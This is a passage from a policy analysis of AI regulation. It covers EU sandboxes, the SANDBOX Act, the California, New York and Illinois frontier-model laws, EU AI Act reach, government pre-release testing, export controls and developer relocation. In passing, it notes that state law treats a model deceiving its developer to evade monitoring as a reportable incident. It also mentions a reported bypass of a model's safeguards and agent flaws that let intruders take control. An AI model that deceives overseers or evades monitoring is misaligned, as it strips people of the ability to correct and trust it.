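The EU's AI Act requires every member country to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The 2024 Act set a deadline of August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have since negotiated a postponement. The sandboxes are mainly for companies preparing to sell high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and small companies get priority.

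A company in a European sandbox generally still has to follow the law. It agrees with the national authority on a plan for developing and testing its system, and officials advise it on how to meet the AI Act's requirements. If the company follows the plan and the advice in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others. Officials can stop a test if a serious risk cannot be reduced. At the end, the company receives a report that it can use as evidence of compliance.

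Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, surveyed the preparations of all 27 countries as of June 2025 and warned of "sandbox arbitrage." The Act relies on broad principles, so authorities in two countries could interpret the same requirement differently. A company could take its system to the authority with the easier interpretation and then sell throughout the single market. Some governments also have a motive to be accommodating, because they hope an early sandbox will attract AI businesses.

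The EU has two main safeguards against this. The European Commission must set common rules for how sandboxes select, supervise and release participants, and national authorities must coordinate through the AI Board, which has a member from each country. Ahern argues that both bodies need to act decisively, because many national programs were taking shape before common guidance existed. Harmonization also makes a lax sandbox in one country matter more to the others, because the Act requires every country to recognize participation in another's sandbox. By contrast, other governments could decline to follow the Dutch approval of Tesla's system.

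Arbitrage is worthwhile only if a sandbox offers something valuable, and Ahern doubts that many companies will want to join. Participants have to show confidential information to a regulator, get no exemption from the rules, and leave without a legal presumption that their system complies. They can get that presumption by following official technical standards. For most kinds of high-risk system, the company can also do the required assessment itself, so it has little reason to let an official watch its tests. For now, a lack of participants seems a likelier problem in Europe than governments competing to offer the most lenient sandbox.

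### The SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill to create a federal program. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that obstruct its AI product. The company would have to describe the possible risks to health, safety and consumers, and how it would reduce them. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for a total of up to ten years. The office would also recommend to Congress which waived regulations to change permanently.

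Cruz argues that many federal rules predate modern AI and slow American companies in their competition with China. He says companies in a sandbox would still be responsible for harm to consumers and would have to report incidents. Utah officials also argue that existing rules are outdated, and they are often right. For example, a law may require a human signature whether or not a machine can do the job safely.

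The Center for American Progress, a think tank, opposes the SANDBOX Act. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, written for the center by Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner in September 2026, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

The bill's design partly supports this criticism. In Utah, the agency with expertise in the field must sign every waiver. Under the bill, a company could appeal an agency's refusal to the White House office, which could overrule the agency. That office promotes American technology and has little experience of supervising drugs, aircraft or banks. Ten years is also long for an experiment, since a company could build a large business on a waiver and make it politically difficult to end. A national waiver would leave no unaffected state for comparison.

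### What evidence from Utah would settle

So far, Utah's prescription pilot seems to have reduced patient protection very little. In the first phase, a physician approved renewals, and patients went through identity checks and answered more questions than a busy doctor might ask. Protection drops mainly when software begins issuing renewals without a physician's approval. The state could also learn the most at that stage, but only if it measures what happens to patients.

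The most useful evidence would compare Doctronic's patients with similar Utahns who renew the same drugs through a doctor. Insurance and hospital records could show whether one group had more bleeding, falls, emergency visits or missed doses. Independent physicians could also review a random sample of cases, using the full medical record and without knowing what the AI decided. The benchmarks in Doctronic's agreement instead track approval, agreement with physicians, technical success, requests for a human, speed and satisfaction, although the company must separately report any harm it learns about.

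If serious harm followed 1 in 1,000 ordinary renewals and 2 in 1,000 AI renewals, the state would need about 23,500 patients in each group for such a comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No single pilot's review phases include nearly that many. States could reach that number sooner by pooling their results, but they would first have to agree on what to measure, which is harder when competing sandboxes have separately negotiated terms.

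It also matters whether the office responds to bad results. It has removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from Doctronic's list, made it harder to leave the first phase and moved to restore patients' legal protections. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, who could read the published agreement, raised the concern about flecainide in public comments; it did not come from the trial's data. The office has also promised not to advance any company that misses a benchmark. If a company misses one and the office holds it back, that would be good evidence that the state is running an experiment and not just deregulating gradually.

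## State laws on frontier models and the threat to leave

Utah and Texas waive rules so that AI companies can try new products, while other states have written new rules for developers of frontier models. California was the first to try, with a 2024 bill that opponents warned would drive companies and engineers out of the state. The governor vetoed it, but California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws.

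### The fight over Senate Bill 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, as Brice reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024). Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The developer would also have had to test the model, hire an outside auditor every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model under the developer's control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

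Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment (a16z, 2024).

The best-known warning about departures came in OpenAI's letter to Wiener, dated August 21, 2024. OpenAI (2024) mainly argued that Congress should regulate frontier models, because federal agencies have the expertise on biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It added that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, though it did not say that OpenAI itself would leave. It also endorsed a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from the San Francisco Bay Area, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in the state.

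Wiener replied that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill covered any company that did business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. He added that the technology industry had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law, and that it had not come true.

The reply answers some of these warnings better than others. Incorporating in another state is cheap but would not help, since the safety rules do not depend on where a company is incorporated. Moving the engineers would be expensive, and the law would still apply if the company kept its Californian customers. Withholding models from Californians was a more credible threat, since Apple and Meta had already withheld AI models from Europe. But a developer that did this in California would lose its customers in the country's most populous state, and the law might still apply if its researchers stayed there.

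Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic uses. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry's location in mind. The warnings that companies would leave may have influenced him, but his message does not mention that possibility.

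### What the three laws require

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, exactly one year after the veto. The bill, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

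SB 53 still selects models by size, which Newsom had criticized in 2024. The main change from SB 1047 is that it requires less of developers. It has no duties before training, no shutdown requirement, no yearly audit and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, later state bills also dropped other disputed parts of SB 1047, such as its liability provisions.

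A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control.

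The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of its models. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

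SB 53 lets each developer decide what its framework contains and how much risk to accept. Officials do not examine a model before its release, and no test result can legally block the release. Legislators acknowledged in the law that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The law adds a ban on quietly abandoning a framework or lying about following it.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents," such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) only if the theft results in death, injury or a catastrophe.

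New York's legislature first passed a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It banned the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, closely tracks California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers also dropped coverage of "distilled" models, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

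New York kept some requirements that California lacks. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and pay a share of the cost of a new state oversight office.

Illinois adopted a similar law on July 6, 2026. The state was the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's transparency and safety-framework requirements, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

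The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted documents, prohibits financial ties between the auditor and the developer, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as the FDA's plan to let drug companies pay their own advisers.

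| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
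| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |

All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. They all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and far less for the leading ones, so publicity may deter these companies more than the fine does.

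### Would moving headquarters help?

California's SB 53 applies to a developer even if its computers, offices and employees are all outside the state. To enforce the law in court, the state would need some connection to the company, but selling to Californians would probably be enough. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin and kept its Californian customers should therefore expect SB 53 to still apply. Moving might make more difference to its employees, since a court could decide that California's whistleblower protections do not cover people who work in Texas.

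New York's law covers only frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Deploying a model means making it available to others, so a California company that offers its model to New Yorkers is covered even if it has no office there. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* uses almost the same words for the disclosure statement that large developers must file. The penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

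All three are mainly market-access laws, so moving headquarters would not be enough to escape them. But New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated in the state, which leaves a gap for internal deployment. A company that sells one model in New York could train a stronger one in Texas, let only its Texas employees use it, and argue that New York's law does not cover the stronger model. That argument would be harder to make in California, whose law has no such clause.

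A company could challenge the laws in court instead of moving. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against such trade or burden it excessively. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that some proposals in California and New York would impose costs far beyond those states. MultiState suggests that the explicit limit on the scope of New York's law could help the state defend it.

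The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Most of the affected farmers were in other states, but the law treated them the same as farmers in California. The frontier laws also treat local and outside developers alike. A court could still find that the burden they place on interstate trade clearly exceeds their local benefits.

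### No departure to count

No frontier developer is known to have left any of the three states, or withheld a frontier model from one, because of these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. xAI still had its main office in California in April 2026, more than three months after SB 53 took effect.

The best-known relocations had causes other than AI laws. In July 2024 Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, citing a state law on what schools tell parents about a child's gender identity. A month later, he supported SB 1047. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave.

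Office openings are weaker evidence. OpenAI announced a New York office in October 2024, eight months before the legislature passed the RAISE Act. A company may also open an office just to be near customers and recruits.

The warnings about SB 1047 were never tested, because the bill never became law. SB 53 requires much less of companies, and most of it covers things the leading developers already did. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet. So far, companies have shown only that they will stay in a state with a mild law that would still apply to them if they left.

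Companies also had less reason to threaten to leave over the later bills. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, while two business groups opposed it and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. In New York, PYMNTS reported that IBM and Meta opposed the original RAISE Act, arguing that small developers could not afford to comply. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it covered only companies spending at least $100 million on training frontier models.

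### Are states undercutting one another?

People who worry about a race to the bottom expect states to offer developers lighter rules than California's. An Illinois bill came close to this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety plan and a transparency report. Developers could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. The law Illinois enacted five months later contains no such shield and adds audits.

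Offering lighter rules would attract few developers, since a lab that moved would still have to follow California's law to keep its California customers. In the ten-unit example, almost no units would move.

More states have been adding rules. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reported similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reported that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 and that the Illinois bill had passed with nearly unanimous bipartisan support. Jones (2026) describes the same trend in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, written for a trade group that had opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. Utah competes for AI companies with its sandbox, but in September 2026 its governor called for mandatory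 safety reports, which would bring the state closer to California's approach.

New York is also competing for AI testing by offering public facilities rather than lighter rules. On November 10, 2026, Governor Hochul announced the opening of a center to test frontier models independently and train safety researchers, as Spangler reported in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026). She had announced the project in January, with $30 million from the Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and other donors. More than 80 scientists will take part, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). They will use computers from Empire AI, a state-backed research project, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

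The center will study whether AI systems are secure, and whether people can manipulate them or use them to produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). But the RAISE Act's safety and reporting rules do not require developers to give the center their models before release. Unless developers cooperate, the center's researchers can test only what the public can already use. The state's oversight office is also new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time appointment in September, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect.

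Fear of losing companies may have weakened the laws before they passed, even though this record does not support a simple race to the bottom. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state bills by a Washington think tank, finds that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones that reflected industry practice became law. The differences between the three laws also fit this explanation. California has the most to lose if developers leave and has the mildest law, while Illinois, where no leading developer has its headquarters, has the only audit requirement. But Illinois acted last and could build on the other two laws, which may explain the difference instead.

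### One state's rules for the whole country

Supporters of federal pre-emption fear the opposite, that the strictest large state will set the rules for the whole country. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in his testimony at the congressional hearing "AI at a Crossroads" that many states were importing European-style regulation and that Congress needed to set a national policy. A developer in Texas may have to follow a framework law that Texans had no vote on, and if the law slows the release of a model, customers in Texas also have to wait for it.

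The evidence supports this prediction better than that of a race to the bottom. A developer normally offers the same model nationwide, so writing one safety framework is easier than writing fifty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026). At that share, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, all from the United States, would risk about $200 million a year by leaving all three states.

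Illinois legislators can require every leading developer to pay for audits without putting many local jobs at risk. Companies and customers elsewhere will bear most of the cost, and people elsewhere will receive most of the benefit if the audits expose a dangerous practice. A state acting alone can therefore set rules that are too strict or too weak for the country as a whole.

For now, the national standard is easy to meet. A developer can publish one framework for all three states and follow the shorter reporting deadlines everywhere. This also weakens another common argument for pre-emption, that developers face a patchwork of conflicting laws. Levi and colleagues call the new state laws a "patchwork", but Davis Wright Tremaine calls the same three laws substantially harmonized. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*, which covers state AI laws enacted from 2023 to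 2025, also finds a growing consensus. Differences between the laws cause little trouble if every developer follows the strictest state, but they would become a serious problem if one state required something that another prohibited.

### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

Congress could address either fear, but each would need a different kind of law. A federal minimum would prevent states from offering weaker rules but let them add stricter ones, as the Clean Air Act does for power plants. A federal maximum would prevent California or Illinois from going further than Congress. If Congress set a maximum without adequate rules of its own, the whole country would have the weak protection that a race to the bottom is supposed to produce.

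Congress has so far rejected the most extreme limit on state AI laws, a moratorium. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and House Republicans later gave up on adding a moratorium to the annual defense bill, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states himself. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, he argued in a December 2025 executive order that 50 different sets of rules would slow innovation. He directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome," and told the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. He also threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from states with AI laws. The White House said it would not target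 laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

The order sets neither a minimum nor a maximum, because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. To overturn a state law, the task force would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law. By mid-June 2026, the Associated Press had found no sign that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. Illinois passed its law despite the threat.

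In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that did not fit its policy, which would limit how strict state laws could be. A bipartisan House draft followed in June, but leading members of both parties criticized it. The SANDBOX Act, by contrast, would waive federal rules and leave state laws in place.

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so the effect on SB 53 and similar laws is unclear. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, partly because the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk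 in court. Even this narrow power would go beyond the three state laws, none of which lets officials block a model as too dangerous.

Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework for frontier AI that autumn. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded that any federal law must replace the state laws with a single standard (Londono, 2026, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*). All three state laws provide for a less drastic arrangement, in which developers can satisfy state reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, although Illinois would accept one only if it also required independent audits.

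Members of the Congress elected in November 2026 have shown interest in stricter AI rules, but the president wants light regulation and could veto a bill, as Londono noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). A deadlock would leave the state laws in force. The first requirements in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress convenes.

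## Where frontier models are tested and released

The state laws apply mainly once a developer offers a model to the public. By then the developer has trained the model, tested it and often used it internally for weeks or months. These steps can take place in different countries, so a government that wants to attract or restrain frontier AI companies can try to do so at any of several stages.

### Five stages from training to release

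Training is the stage of development most tied to a place, because it needs a data center with thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, though engineers can supervise it from another continent. They test the model during and after training, usually in an isolated computing environment meant to keep it off the internet.

Employees then start using the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. This internal deployment has become a large part of AI research. In a letter reported by Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, Britain's AI Security Institute noted that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding stock. Some developers also let outside evaluators test the model. Finally, the developer sells access to it over the internet or publishes its weights so that anyone can run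 it.

| Stage | What ties it to a place | Law that applies | What another government could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data center, electricity, chips | Export controls, local permits, copyright law where the copying happens | Cheap power, fast permits, looser copyright rules |
| Internal testing | The developer's staff and computers | Mostly ordinary law, such as the ban on computer intrusion | Little, since few places have special rules |
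| Internal deployment | Employees and the company's network | California's reporting rules, and export controls if foreigners have access | No duty to report |
| Outside evaluation | Expert testers and secure facilities | Mostly voluntary agreements | Better testers |
| Release | Customers | Market-access rules, such as the EU's AI Act | Little, since the rules follow the customer |

A host with light rules can offer companies real savings on training. It has less to offer between training and release, because few governments regulate what a company does with an unreleased model.

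### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its offices or computers. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

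The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could test a dangerous model in Paris without following the Act's rules for models, as long as it never offered the model in Europe. The exemption is less useful to a developer that wants European customers, because it must document how it trained and tested the model. Guidance from the European Commission also treats a model's life as starting with its main training run. The Act can therefore influence how a laboratory in San Francisco tests a model it plans to sell in Europe, much as the FDA can influence a drug trial in Lima when the company running it wants to sell the drug in the United States.

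Internal deployment is harder to regulate under the Act. The Act's preamble suggests that a model is not on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used a model only to help design the next one could argue that this use fits the description.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a company to withdraw a model. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. By December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and developers had until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties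 began.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its safety framework under California's law and the public summary that the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for. It covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections, which the EU's code lists as a risk but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include. This is a modest Brussels effect, since a European requirement now appears in a document that OpenAI also publishes to meet California's law. But OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after release, so the European rule may have changed what OpenAI documents more than how it tests its models.

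### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have held back AI products from Europe several times, though mostly because of privacy and competition law. In 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator said Google had given it too little information. Bard launched there in July, about two months after its release in most other countries.

Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because it considered European regulation unpredictable. Its main concern was whether privacy law let it train on Europeans' posts. That September, its license for the Llama 3.2 vision models excluded developers based in the EU. Apple also delayed its AI features for the iPhone in the EU in 2024, arguing that an EU competition law might force it to open its devices to rivals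 in ways that endangered users' privacy. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch.

Other explanations are possible. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's decision as an admission that the features would disable competition. A company may also withhold a product to put pressure on lawmakers, or launch in one region first because it lacks the computing capacity to launch everywhere at once. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU and Britain in February 2025. The AI Act alone cannot explain that delay, because Britain had no equivalent law.

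Most of these products arrived within a year, which suggests that companies were postponing sales more than abandoning the market. The delays are also weak evidence of how developers would respond to strict safety testing, because none of these companies gave dangerous capabilities as its reason for the delay.

### What government evaluators offer

Governments began testing AI models before release under voluntary agreements. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late 2024 the two jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI focuses on the risks of cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according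 to Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026).

The value of a test depends on what the developer gives evaluators. A finished product usually refuses dangerous requests, which hides what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. Evaluators therefore learn more from a version without safeguards. OpenAI says it gave the British institute such versions in 2025, along with unpublished details of its safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI found two flaws in an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an intruder take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

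Neither institute can approve a model, block its release or excuse a developer from any law, so neither can offer much leniency. They attract evaluations because they employ skilled testers and can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the British institute's help to AI companies and other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The British budget also added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defenses, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

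Competition between evaluators could still weaken the tests. A company that volunteers its model decides when the evaluators get it and for how long, so an institute that embarrasses a developer risks worse access next time. A legal right to test models would remove that risk, but neither country's institute has one. The FDA's plan to let drug companies pay their own advisers creates a similar problem.

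### Washington's voluntary review

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026, directed US officials to develop a second kind of evaluation, a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

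President Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the executive order because it might hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that he did not want to threaten the country's lead over China. Officials had also considered a 90-day review, as Mondaq notes, and probably shortened it for the same reason. This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry between countries has weakened a planned check on frontier models. However, no American developer was about to move to China. Trump worried that American companies would lose their lead while they waited, and a government can worry about that even if its companies will never leave.

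The government then acted much more harshly than its order suggested. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the government placed Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 under export controls. It believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that competing models carried the same risk. Others suspect the government had a different motive, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

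The order let Americans keep using the two models, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations it was close to a total ban in practice, because Anthropic could not quickly separate American users from foreigners. Some of the employees who built and maintained the models were also foreign nationals. An export control can therefore affect internal deployment in San Francisco, which neither the EU's AI Act nor any state law restricts.

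An American order, rather than a European rule, cut off Europeans' access to these models. Brookings argues that the order made other governments want their own AI systems more. The administration later changed course. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticized the change as part of an unpredictable policy.

OpenAI was more accommodating and, under pressure from the administration, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group that the government had vetted. It also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026). The Center for American Progress concludes that the "voluntary" framework has become a de facto licensing system. That fairly describes the pressure on companies, although the order creates no license to apply for and no published standard to meet.

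Officials completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers must limit their own employees' access to a model during the 30 days, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. These terms are much stricter than the state laws, which only require reports on internal deployment. The limits on access could also hurt a developer more than a delay in sales would, because its researchers may depend on the model for their work.

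The framework does not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, once they are released. Chinese companies publish many such models and have no need to please the US government, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out. Five Democratic senators warned that unpredictable limits on American models could push customers toward Chinese ones, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted clear public criteria and a way for developers to appeal, which would make the limits more predictable without ending the review.

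The American review may also compete with Britain's. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose its early access to American models, however good its testers are.

### The case that developers will move

*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University article by Tshilidzi Marwala, compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles down the coast. Marwala argues that a developer may move its work from a country that requires demanding tests of advanced models to one that does not, which makes avoiding safety rules a competitive advantage. Unlike small companies, large ones can afford lawyers to find the gaps between countries' rules.

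Companies have encouraged the fear that strict rules will drive them away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. In a 2025 response to a British consultation on copyright, OpenAI asked for a broad right to train models on copyrighted works. The company presented clear, permissive rules as Britain's chance to become the AI capital of Europe.

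The copyright example is the more convincing one because a developer can train a model abroad, just as Google scanned books in the United States. The photo agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain.

Safety rules for released models do not depend on where the training took place, and Marwala gives no example of a frontier developer that moved to escape such rules. Altman threatened to stop serving European customers, which moving a laboratory would not have required. Marwala's argument would become stronger if governments began to require demanding tests during training or internal deployment, since developers could avoid rules based on where that work takes place by moving it.

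*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes a related argument, that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a technological lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that speed makes the country safer. Abiri questions whether a lead would last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Abiri also argues that clear rules attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and that speed does not make a country safer, because rivals soon acquire the same dangerous capabilities and nobody has kept the safeguards.

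The shrinking gap can also support the case against delay. It closed by about half a percentage point a month. If a review stopped only American progress and the gap kept closing at that pace, a 90-day review would erase about 1.6 points, most of the remaining lead, and a 30-day review about 0.5. A government that thinks even a brief lead is decisive will therefore resist delay more as its lead shrinks. This calculation exaggerates the loss, because developers keep working on other models during a review, but it shows why a short lead does not settle whether to delay. Abiri's comparison with environmental rules also fits AI less well than cars, because carmakers had years to adapt.

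The title of Abiri's "Mutually Assured Deregulation" is also in tension with the claim that deregulation harms the country that tries it. If that claim is right, each country should keep its rules whatever the others do, and no agreement is necessary. Deregulation resembles a prisoner's dilemma only if a country gains by loosening its rules alone, which is more plausible when much of the harm falls abroad.

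### Could a developer leave the United States?

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could stop a frontier company from leaving and probably would. It considers a company that wants to escape the American government's power entirely and so must move its chips, employees, money and model weights abroad. It compares the likely reaction to the shock that would follow if the weapons maker Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada.

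Two existing laws would give the president most of the necessary power. The first covers exports of advanced chips, and taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps it. The second, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), lets the president freeze assets and block transactions involving foreigners after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood thinks IEEPA could cover transfers of money and model weights. The president can use either law without a vote in Congress, and violations can lead to prison.

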